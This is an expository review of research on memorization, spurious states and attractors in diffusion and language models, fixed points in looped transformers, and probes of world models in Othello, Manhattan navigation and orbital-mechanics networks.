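Larger networks kept copying their training images at larger training set sizes. On CIFAR-10, the peak in spurious images came at 2,568 training images for a network with 8.9 million weights and at 5,862 for one with 35.7 million. This fits the idea that spurious states appear when a memory exceeds its capacity.

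Models with smaller training sets also trained on each image more times. Every CIFAR-10 model trained for 500,000 steps of up to 128 images, so each image was used about 32,000 times in a set of 2,000 but about 1,280 times in the full set of 50,000. Pham's thesis cites a finding by Bonnaire and colleagues that the training time before memorization sets in grows in proportion to the size of the training set. The ranges in the table therefore apply to this length of training. With fewer steps, copying might give way to generalization at smaller training set sizes.

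### Basins and flat directions

Duplicates are indirect evidence of a basin, so Pham and colleagues also measured basins directly. They added noise to a generated image, let the model remove it, and checked whether the same image came back. They used the largest amount of noise from which the image was usually recovered as a radius, and calculated the volume of a ball with that radius.

Memorized images had the largest basins, spurious images came next, and generalized images had much smaller ones. As the training set grew, the basins of memorized images shrank until they were close in size to those of spurious images. The order of the basin sizes is more informative than the volumes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a radius only 10% larger multiplies the volume by about $10^{127}$, and a real basin is unlikely to be a ball.

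The next step was to examine the shape of the energy around each image. If a small change to the image in some direction hardly alters the network's correction, the energy is nearly flat in that direction. Every point on the circle has one flat direction, while an isolated minimum has none.

For the digits, the clothing and the churches, memorized images had the fewest flat directions during the transition, spurious images had more, and generalized images had the most. For CIFAR-10, the three kinds overlapped heavily throughout. On all four collections, the energy around the training images became flatter as their number grew, as expected if separate wells merge into a valley. So the evidence for flattening is stronger than the evidence that spurious images always have an intermediate shape.

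### Candidates from Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's training set is far too large to search fully for duplicates, so Pham and colleagues picked a few captions from it, used them as prompts, and measured the curvature of the energy around the resulting images.

The images with the sharpest curvature were exact copies of the training image paired with the caption. Some with intermediate curvature reproduced the training image with changes, such as a different rug or curtains, and changed little with different starting noise. Those with the least curvature varied more from run to run and were less like the training image.

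These cases fit the pattern from the smaller models but cannot show how common it is, because Pham and colleagues chose the examples by hand and some of the prompts came from earlier studies of memorization. A spurious state may also contain little that is new. Most people would call the room with a new rug an altered copy, but it counts as new because it does not match the training image closely enough.

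### Are spurious states only failed recall?

A spurious state counts as an error in a memory, and calling it "creativity" in an image generator may only relabel that error.

Part of the answer is that the task has changed. A generator is supposed to produce images that could have come from the same source as its training data, so an image that isn't in that data is not necessarily a mistake. But a new image also has to be correct to count as generalization, and the one-sleeved shirt probably isn't, since real shirts rarely have one sleeve. The model seems to have combined parts of different shirts without following the rule that sleeves come in pairs. Pham cites a proposal by Kamb and Ganguli that diffusion models compose new images from local patches of training images, which would produce this kind of error.

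Spurious states can also lie close to valid examples that the network never stored. Pham describes a result by Kalaj and colleagues (2025) on Hopfield networks whose patterns are built from a shared set of random features. When these networks stored more patterns than their usual capacity, new attractors formed near unstored examples from the same source, and the stored examples remained retrievable. With unrelated random patterns, the same overload causes a blackout, in which the stored patterns can no longer be retrieved.

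The Hebbian rule may explain why shared features matter, because it adds all the examples into the same weights. As more examples go in, the peculiarities of each one average out, and the weights increasingly reflect the features they all share. The overloaded network therefore loses some detail about individual examples but gains information about their source. A new combination of the shared features then fits the weights about as well as an old one.

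This makes it plausible that spurious states in diffusion models are an early form of generalization, but the experiments only show that the two appear at about the same time. Pham writes that the work does not prove spurious states cause generalization. Both could result from the network running out of room to store each image separately. A test for a causal link would have to suppress the spurious states without changing the data or the network's size, and check whether generalization still appeared.

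Spurious states are also limited as an explanation because they become rare again with more training data, while generalized images come to dominate. A model that has learned the data well has a nearly flat valley instead of new isolated attractors.

### Unseen sentences as fixed points

Text offers a better test of correctness, because researchers can keep real sentences out of training and see what a model does with them. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that generate text by diffusion. These models start with a sequence of random tokens and repeatedly revise every position, whereas most language models write one token after another. During training, random tokens replace some of the tokens in a sequence, and the network learns to predict the original token at every position from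 the whole damaged sequence.

Such a network can have attractors even if it has no energy function. To explain why, Pham and colleagues analysed a simpler network of units with values $+1$ and $-1$ that learns to predict each unit from all the others. A training pattern $x$ is a fixed point when the margin $M_\ell=x_\ell h_\ell$ is positive for every unit $\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the weighted input to that unit. A basin of attraction requires larger margins, because errors in a few other units could make a barely positive margin negative.

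For each training pattern, learning changes the weight between units $\ell$ and $m$ in proportion to

$$x_\ell\,x_m\,\big(1-\tanh M_\ell\big).$$

The product $x_\ell x_m$ is Hebb's rule. The factor in brackets is 1 when the margin is zero and about 0.04 when the margin is 2, so training concentrates on the units that an error could most easily flip. This enlarges the margins and creates basins around the training patterns, as D'Amico and colleagues showed earlier. The weights between two units can differ by direction, so the network may have no energy function. A language diffusion model also learns to predict each token from its context, but it uses a transformer instead of a single table of weights. The analysis therefore suggests that such a model could have basins but doesn't prove that it does.

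Pham and colleagues trained 162 models on the One Billion Word benchmark, a standard text dataset, in sequences of 128 tokens. The models had about 24, 135 or 384 million parameters and were trained on between 0.01% and 100% of the training text. In the main test, they replaced some tokens in 5,000 training sequences and 5,000 unseen test sequences, ran the model, and counted how many of the replaced tokens it restored.

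With little training data, the models restored training text perfectly but failed on test text. In one example, the smallest model, trained on 0.07% of the data, changed every token of an unseen sentence. As the share of data grew, the recovery rate fell for training text and rose for test text until the two were equal. Larger models needed more data to reach this point, as larger image models did.

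In another version of the test, the models always chose the most probable token instead of sampling. Once a model had enough data, it left an undamaged test sequence unchanged, so the sequence was a fixed point even though it was not in the training data. This result means more than it would for an autoencoder, which can leave any input unchanged by copying it. The researchers kept the noise setting at its maximum however little damage there was, so the model had no cue that the text was already clean.

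Premise 2, that fixed points are stored patterns, therefore fails for these models too. A sentence is a fixed point if each of its tokens is the most probable one given the others. This depends on the sentence and on what the model has learned about language, so a sentence that was not in the training data can be a fixed point.

### What recovery and entropy measure

A fixed point is not necessarily an attractor, and even slight damage to test text brought its recovery below 100%. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a high recovery rate does not prove that a test sequence has a basin, since the model might be good at predicting missing words. They still call the regions around test sequences basins because the result stays close to the original sentence and many sentences have several valid completions. The replacement tokens were usually grammatical and made sense.

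On this reading, a sentence lies in a flat valley like the ring of points on the circle, and moving along the valley gives equivalent wordings. Pham and colleagues have not yet tested this. Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" gives a well-formed sentence that may report the wrong day, so some flat directions could change the facts rather than the phrasing.

They also looked for a sign of memorization that does not depend on restoring known text. For each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The entropy of these probabilities, called the conditional entropy, is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

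In models that had memorized their data, the entropy was close to zero for training text and for much of the text they generated. With somewhat more data, the entropies of training and generated text moved apart. With the full training set, they overlapped again, but well above zero. Matching entropies near zero therefore point to memorization, but a match alone doesn't distinguish memorization from generalization.

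Some tokens still had near-zero entropy even in models that generalized. Pham and colleagues suspect that these are function words and parts of fixed expressions. One sentence can therefore contain some words that the model predicts with near certainty and others for which it has many options.

The quality of the generated text changed along with these measures. Pham and colleagues measured it by calculating the text's perplexity with GPT-2 Large, an older language model. Perplexity is low when text is easy to predict. It was low while the models were copying, rose during the transition, and fell again to a steady level. Since copied text also had low perplexity, a good fluency score is no evidence against copying.

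None of this measures how likely a model is to produce a particular training sentence when it starts from noise. A sentence can be stable even if the model is almost unable to reach it. Averages over many sentences can also hide a few that the model has memorized.

Still, equal recovery of training and test text is good evidence against lookup of whole sentences, because sentences in the training set no longer have an advantage on average. The model could be looking up shorter pieces, though. It could restore "of" in "the United States of America" from the phrase alone. Restoring the right name later in a story may require keeping track of who did what. The recovery rates count both kinds of token equally.

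## Fixed points inside language models

A language diffusion model revises a complete text repeatedly, so we can check whether another revision leaves a sentence unchanged. Most language models instead pass the text through a stack of layers once, add one token and repeat the process. Several research groups have still described these models as systems with attractors, and one group placed the training data at those attractors.

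### Layers as a memory of the training set

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scaling Laws*, set out to explain why a larger transformer does not always perform better. They treated each training text as one long pattern, made by joining the vectors of all its tokens, and assumed three things:

1. Once training has saturated, the model has memorized the training texts, and each has its own basin of attraction.
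2. Every test text lies in the basin of some training text.
3. The basins do not overlap.

An attention layer alone could not be this memory, because its patterns are the tokens of the prompt. Niu and colleagues therefore combined it with the feed-forward network, whose weights stay the same for every prompt. For $d$ training texts $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_d$, the energy of a state $x$ is

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_{i=1}^{d} e^{-\lVert x-\rho_i\rVert^2}.$$

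If all patterns have the same length, this energy is the continuous Hopfield energy at $\beta=2$, apart from a factor of 2 and a constant. It is at most the squared distance to the nearest training text, and at least that squared distance minus $\ln d$, which is about 14 for a million texts. Lowering the energy is therefore roughly a search for the nearest training text.

Niu and colleagues modeled many layers by dividing the training texts among them. Layer $t$ has an energy $E_t$ for its own share of the texts and moves the state to the point of lowest $E_t$ within a short distance. A global energy, $-\ln\sum_t e^{-E_t}$, stays close to the lowest of the layer energies. They derived from this model that the loss cannot fall below about 1 under certain conditions. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the transformer gives to the correct next token. They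 compared the theory with GPT-2 on datasets of several sizes and with ordinary transformers trained on 2 million tokens, and reported that the results agreed.

This agreement is weak support for the memory itself. Niu and colleagues quote a standard formula for the loss of the Chinchilla language models that also has a floor, at 1.61, and involves no assumption about stored texts. A floor near 1 is also odd for a memory, because a model that had memorized a text could predict each token almost with certainty, with a loss near zero.

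The bigger problem is that the argument assumes its conclusion. If every test text lies in a training text's basin, the model can only retrieve training texts. In the language diffusion experiments, however, unseen sentences were also fixed points. Niu and colleagues also mention models that showed no sign of saturation after 2 trillion tokens, so the first assumption may not apply to those models.

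The theory is now mainly of historical interest. Later studies have measured hidden states, the vectors a model computes for its tokens between input and output, instead of assuming where the attractors are.

### Three processes that researchers call dynamics

A fixed point requires a single map we can apply repeatedly. Only one of the three processes researchers study in language models clearly has such a map.

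| Process | What happens at each step | Is a fixed point well defined? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of one pass | the state goes through a new layer with its own weights | no, because no map repeats |
| Looped block | the same layers act on their own output | yes, for a given prompt |
| Token-by-token generation | the text gains a token | not for the whole text, which keeps growing |

In an ordinary forward pass, layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 would leave unchanged. States from different prompts can still contract toward each other over several layers, but the number of steps is limited, and we cannot run the process further to see where it would end.

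Generated text can't be a fixed point because it keeps getting longer, but its recent part can repeat. Suppose a model takes only the last 1,000 tokens as input and always adds the most probable next token. There are finitely many possible windows of 1,000 tokens, and each determines the next, so the model must eventually enter a cycle. A fixed point would be a window filled with a single token that the model keeps repeating.

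Real models can fall into such loops while working through a problem. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes models that repeat a number or a whole statement. In a looping model with 14 billion parameters, the average hidden states of successive sentences cycled through the same few points. Simple classifiers could distinguish looping states from normal ones with high accuracy. However, the model is repeating text it has just written, so the cycle is not evidence that the model has stored a training text.

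### Whether looped models settle

Looped language models run the same block of layers several times before producing each token, which adds computation without adding weights. Some receive the encoded prompt again at every repetition, while others receive it only at the start, so later repetitions get information about the prompt only from the state that the layers update.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 repetitions on mathematical word problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its final state. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama settled quickly. Ouro, which receives the prompt only at the start, kept drifting.

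In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point. Suppose that a block of three layers leaves a state $X$ unchanged, so that $B_3(B_2(B_1(X)))=X$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

$$B_1\big(B_3(B_2(Y))\big)=Y, \qquad Y=B_1(X).$$

The state after the first layer is therefore also a fixed point of the same layers applied in a cycle starting with the second and ending with the first. The state still changes from layer to layer within the block, but it goes through the same sequence of values on every repetition.

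In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens cycled or drifted instead of settling, and a long system prompt raised this to 0.14%. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye, but these exceptions remained rare when they varied the thresholds.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) applied a looser criterion to eight models. They counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first.

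| Model | Prompt at every repetition? | Tokens that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, Parcae, Rec-OLMo | yes | 98–100% |
| Ouro-2.6B | no | 93–96% |
| Ouro-1.4B, tuned for reasoning | no | 40–62% |
| Ouro-1.4B | no | 10–19% |

The Ouro models ran for only six repetitions, so the figure for Ouro-2.6B shows that its states slowed down but not that they reached a fixed point.

As with autoencoders, settling is not evidence of learning. Blayney and colleagues also looped untrained models with 12 layers. Most designs settled if they received the input at every repetition, and none did without it. In one design without repeated input, the states grew without limit, so each further step hardly changed their direction. That design therefore seemed to settle when the researchers compared only the directions of its states.

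### The prompt determines the fixed point

A model with a single number as its state shows why the repeated input matters:

$$h_{t+1}=\rho\,h_t+e,$$

where $e$ represents the prompt and $\rho$ is a fixed weight. If $\rho$ is between $-1$ and 1, repetition leads to $e/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.5$ and $e=3$, a state that starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. With $e=-1$ it ends at $-2$. The only stored number is 0.5, so the model computes its fixed points from the prompt instead of retrieving them. If the prompt only set the starting value, the state would shrink to 0 whatever the prompt was.

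Real blocks are nonlinear, but many have a linear part that carries the old state forward. In three converted models, Blayney and colleagues found that the largest absolute eigenvalue of this part, the counterpart of $\rho$, was between 0.45 and 0.52. They also trained small models with $\rho$ set by hand and at most 16 repetitions. When they ran these models for more repetitions than in training, the model with $\rho=0.25$ kept predicting text well, while the model with $\rho=1$ had states that kept growing and predictions that became worse.

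This differs from a Hopfield network, where the query is the starting state and determines which of several existing attractors the network reaches. In a loop that rereads the prompt, the starting state is random noise, and the prompt changes the map itself. When Olszowiec and colleagues added further noise fifty times as large as the starting state, the outputs were largely unaffected, probably because each prompt creates its own attractor with a very large basin. Models that receive the prompt only once produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the starting state, because the noise damaged their only copy of the prompt.

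The answer often doesn't require the final state. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens already matched the model's final prediction after one repetition, and further repetitions mostly strengthened those predictions. Huginn was slower, reaching 33% after one repetition and 90% after 8 to 11.

### Solving for the fixed point directly

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, designed a language model whose output is a fixed point by definition. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output vector $y_0$ for each token. A second, usually smaller network $T$ refines it, and the final output $y^*$ satisfies

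$$T(y^*,y_0)=y^*.$$

A solver finds $y^*$ by combining several previous steps to estimate where they converge, and stops when the remaining change is small. During training, differentiating the fixed-point equation gives the gradient at $y^*$ directly, so the computer does not have to store the steps that led there, and memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call these networks Attractor Models, but a solver can also find unstable fixed points, which are not attractors. They argue that training favours stable fixed points because the full gradient contains a factor that grows very large near instability. However, their language models use an approximation that takes less compute and leaves this factor out. Better evidence for attractors comes from an example in which the state quickly contracted to a single point over 16 iterations.

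The models predicted text better than ordinary transformers and Parcae models of the same size:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on held-out text | Perplexity on Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 770 million | 13.08 | 22.37 |
| Parcae | 770 million | 12.49 | 19.71 |
| Attractor Model | 770 million | 12.09 | 15.21 |
| Transformer, twice the training data | 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 17.26 |

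(Lambada tests predictions that depend on a long passage.)

After training, the proposal $y_0$ was already so close to the fixed point that the largest model did about as well without the solver's refinement. The fixed point had served mainly as a training target for the first network.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad tested a smaller model in which $y_0$ sets the starting state but $T$ does not receive it again. Only 12.4% of tokens converged, compared with 99.7% in the normal design, and perplexity rose from 34 to 52. As the one-number example suggests, a useful fixed point must depend on the input.

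### A fixed point that nobody stored

The same method can solve puzzles. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task, an Attractor Model solved 91.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, and found the best route in 93.1% of the mazes in Maze-Hard. A version with 7 million parameters scored 54.3% and 46.7%. An earlier recursive network did worse at the larger size, scoring 74.7% and 85.3% with 7 million parameters but 0% on both tasks with 27 million.

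The Sudoku answers are clearly not copies of training grids. There are more than $6\times10^{21}$ valid completed grids. Swapping digits, rows or columns turns one grid into many others, but all such variants of 1,000 grids would still cover only about one in five million valid grids. The solution to a test puzzle is therefore very unlikely to have appeared in training, so the network has to compute it from the given digits and what its weights encode about the constraints between digits. This contradicts Premise 2, that fixed points are stored patterns, because the fixed point here is a solution the network computed.

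A computed answer can still be wrong. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined the hierarchical reasoning model, an earlier network that repeatedly updates an internal state while rereading the puzzle. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once the answer is correct, and correct answers did persist on the hard test puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme. On nearly complete grids, however, the network kept the right answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed with a single blank cell. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55% to 59.9%.

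The network could also get stuck at a wrong answer. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started it from many states around a right and a wrong answer. States closer to the right answer reached it in one or two steps. Those closer to the wrong answer went there and stayed for many steps, sometimes permanently. This is direct evidence of attraction because they moved the state and observed where the same map took it. But some states escaped, so the wrong answer may sometimes be a region of slow movement, like those Clark found in overloaded memories, rather than a stable fixed point.

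The wrong answer was not a stored grid either. Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes. The count had a shallow local minimum near the wrong answer but was above zero there, whereas every training solution obeys the rules and so has a count of zero. The wrong answer resembles a spurious state, except that it comes from a failed search rather than from interference between memories.

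Ren and Liu describe the network as guessing. Its error typically stays on a plateau for many steps and then suddenly drops to zero, and it tends to settle at the first fixed point it encounters. Extra attempts helped a great deal. Renaming the digits in nine different ways and taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes from ten saved versions of the network raised it to 96.9%. (The Attractor Model's 91.4% did not rely on such votes.)

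"Guessing" fairly describes how the network reaches a fixed point, but random guesses could not solve more than half of these puzzles. The benefit from renaming digits is more informative than the sudden drops in error, because a solver that followed only the rules of Sudoku would solve the renamed puzzles the same way. This network's success therefore depends partly on details that don't matter under the rules.

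### Clusters across the layers of ordinary models

In an ordinary language model, researchers cannot repeat the block to see where its output settles, so they look for signs of attraction across the model's layers. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token's vector through Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They acknowledge that transformers have no built-in dynamics over time, and they use depth as a substitute for time.

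The researchers plotted each of the vector's 4,096 entries against its rate of change from layer to layer. The paths made 10.7 turns on average, compared with about zero when the layers were shuffled, so the order of the layers matters. But any value that repeatedly rises and falls produces turns in such a plot, so the turns don't show that the model would return to the same orbit. The vector also moved further per step in later layers, with the steepest increase in the last third, whereas a state approaching a fixed point should take smaller and smaller steps.

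Fernando and Guitchounts ran a more direct test. They moved the state to various points in a plane and compared its path through the remaining layers with the original path. They describe the paths as self-correcting and the dynamics in the lower layers as "attractor-like". The test used one prompt and varied the state in only two dimensions. It could at most show that the lower layers reduce some disturbances, not that they have a fixed point.

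*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) used the same Llama model but compared different prompts. Its 28 questions about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and *The Lord of the Rings* shared almost no keywords, yet by layer 24 their hidden states had formed a cluster for each fictional world. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19, and natural languages at layer 27.

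Chytas and Singh call the average of each cluster an attractor. To connect these averages to dynamics, they looked for a simple map that, applied repeatedly to the initial states, would produce the states at layer 24. They required the map to be contractive, so it must have a fixed point regardless of what the real layers do. The fit shows that such a map can roughly summarise the change from the initial states to layer 24. Their main comparison was with other concepts, which is a suitable control for clustering but not for attraction.

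The averages contain information that the model uses. When Chytas and Singh subtracted the average for toxic text during generation, a toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7, although the output also matched reference texts less closely. However, adding or subtracting a vector can change the output whether or not nearby states move towards that vector.

Chytas and Singh also converted the averages into tokens. The average for *The Lord of the Rings* gave "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a city in the country where the films were shot, although neither word appeared in the questions. They see this as partial evidence of a "fuzzy" understanding of the world. But the Narnia average also gave "Tolkien", who did not write those books. The averages seem to capture only what tends to occur together, rather than how things are related.

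### Facts in the weights and codes in the prompt

*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) makes the strongest claim about attractors in ordinary language models. It describes facts learned in training as persistent basins in the space of hidden states, and says the prompt only steers the state temporarily. This matches the distinction between training data in the weights and prompt tokens in attention, but adds that the weights store facts as attractors.

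They taught Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 36 layers, a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented names. The original weights stayed frozen, and training changed only adapters, small sets of additional weights that the researchers could attach to different parts of the model. With 53 ways of phrasing the question in training, the results depended strongly on where the adapters were:

| Part with adapters | Recalls trained codes | Reads a code from the prompt |
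|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward networks | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 0% |

The comparison is good evidence that changes to the feed-forward networks can store facts and that changes to the queries and keys mostly cannot. The feed-forward adapters had more weights, since they covered three large matrices per layer. But size can't explain everything, because the adapters on the values had fewer weights than those on the queries and keys and still did better. The model may have been unable to read codes from the prompt because its training examples never required it to, which is a simpler explanation than deep basins.

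When the prompt gave a different code from the one stored in the weights, the model with robust training often produced neither. It got the first digit of the trained code right about 77% of the time but was near chance by the fifth. Its output probabilities showed the same level of confidence as before. A model trained on only one phrasing always produced the code in the prompt.

None of these results require attractors. Liang and colleagues say the term "attractor" is literal, because each layer changes a state $h$ to $h+\Delta(h)$ and a model composes many such steps. But the layers have different weights, so composing them is not the same as repeating one map.

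They also split the Jacobian of each component into a symmetric part, which stretches or shrinks deviations, and an antisymmetric part, which rotates them. The symmetric part was about 25 times larger in the feed-forward networks, and they take this as evidence that these networks create the basins. But the size of the symmetric part doesn't show whether a layer stretches or shrinks deviations. For example, the size is the same whether $\Delta$ multiplies deviations by $-0.5$, in which case the layer halves them, or by $+0.5$, in which case the layer makes them 1.5 times as large.

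Liang and colleagues derived the basins from averages, as in Concept Attractors. For each trained name, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over several phrasings of the question and called the result a basin centre. The distance from a new query to the nearest centre was below 32 for correctly recalled codes and above 104 for invented answers about names outside the training set. This distance separated the two groups perfectly in this test, but the spread of the output probabilities did not.

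This comparison shows a clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar names, but not what causes it. Questions about the same trained name will resemble each other even if nothing pulls their hidden states towards their average. One way to check is to compute centres for the unfamiliar names too. If questions about those names were equally close to their own centres, the closeness would reflect the repeated name rather than a learned basin. Testing for attraction would also require displacing the hidden state to see whether it returns.

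Another result fits poorly with the idea that the nearest basin determines the answer. When the model invented a code for an unfamiliar name, the code often belonged to a trained name. Only about 16% of these codes belonged to the trained name with the nearest centre. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in the final layer, which turns hidden states into tokens.

The distance may still be useful for detecting errors. On 196 ordinary factual questions, without any adapters, it perfectly separated the model's correct answers from its hallucinations, whereas the output probabilities did only slightly better than chance. It was less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It ranked a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the right order about 86% of the time, compared with 66% for the output probabilities.

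## How to tell lookup from a model of the world

Looped networks can settle on wrong answers as well as right ones, so finding a fixed point doesn't show whether a network models the process behind its data. Researchers test this more directly by training a network on records of events in a small world whose true state they know, such as a board game, and checking whether the network keeps track of that state. These tests require no assumptions about attractors or energy functions.

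### A board inside a model of move sequences

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so a reader has to replay the game to know a disc's current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on the transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. In games outside the training set, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They trained a second model without any games that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. It can't have relied on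 memorizing whole transcripts. But different move orders can lead to the same board, so this test doesn't rule out every kind of lookup.

They looked for the board itself by training probes, small classifiers that predict what is on each square from a network's hidden states. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board on its own.

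Editing the hidden states is a better test. Li and colleagues changed them until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, ran the remaining layers, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions had 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, which a table of positions from the training games would not contain. The average there was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit.

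The 2022 probe results are now mainly of historical interest, because *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network uses a simpler code. It represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding one vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position.

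High probe accuracy can still mislead if most of the answer can be read directly from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how accurately one can guess the board by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all flips. This baseline is about 80% accurate, which is better than the linear black-and-white probe. But the "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A player has to work out the flips from the rules, so this is good evidence that the network computes them.

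Part of that computation is lookup. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer collect the moves already played from the transcript. After this step, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. Later layers use the retrieved moves to compute the board state.

The network also takes shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since few empty squares remain and most of them are surrounded by discs. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

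### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the same games. When trained on all the random games, the models made illegal next moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rate was 2.8% to 6.2%. The hidden states of different models also matched closely after a linear transformation. This shows that the models learned similar representations, but it doesn't show that those representations encode the board.

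*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single networks on games with two sets of rules. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear. Editing a network's encoding of the board under one set of rules worked almost as well with the other set's board vectors as with the first set's own vectors.

They also scrambled the names of the squares, so the same game could be written in two unrelated notations. The board vectors for the two notations had a similarity of 0.03, but one rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors after the best rotation. The representation therefore reflects how the squares relate to one another rather than which tokens stand for them.

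Othello-GPT's 0.01% error rate counts only its top choice of move. More recently, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves. This total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58, when few legal moves are left.

### Two routes to the same corner

A network can nearly always choose a legal next step without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, the columns stay open for nearly the whole game, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

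They therefore tested whether a model treats a state the same way regardless of how it got there. If two routes lead to the same corner and the destination is the same, exactly the same onward routes are possible. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checked whether every turn in them also had a probability of at least 1% after the second.

The main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them. Transformers learned from sequences that gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some on random walks. When the model trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The detour test sometimes replaced the model's chosen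 turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read correctly by a probe | Same-corner score | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest in traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The first two models had good probe scores but failed after a few wrong turns. Evidently, a model may be unable to navigate from a location even when a probe can read that location from its hidden states.

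However, the same-corner score is very strict, because one mismatched turn in any of the 30 continuations fails the pair. If each continuation has 50 turns, the 30 together have 1,500, and a mismatch rate of one in a thousand turns would fail 78% of pairs. This may be why the random-walk model scored only 0.50 but handled detours so well.

The reconstructed maps are harder to dismiss. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random departures from an accurate map.

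On the same tests, an Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 at recognizing when two openings lead to the same board, and at least 96% of its games remained valid with detours. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00 at recognizing matching boards. Only about two thirds of its games were valid with 1% detours, and about 5% or fewer with 10% detours. Random games cover many more kinds of position, but there were also far more of them (20 million, compared with about 112,000 championship games), so we can't tell whether variety or quantity explains the difference.

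Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But it scored 0.21 on a test of whether it would allow the same further clues after two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and current models are far more capable, but the test is still useful because it can reveal inconsistencies that don't show up in ordinary accuracy.

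### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model learns from a small amount of new data. A model of the world, if it has one, should guide how it extrapolates.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. Each of four other samples gave a different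 formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

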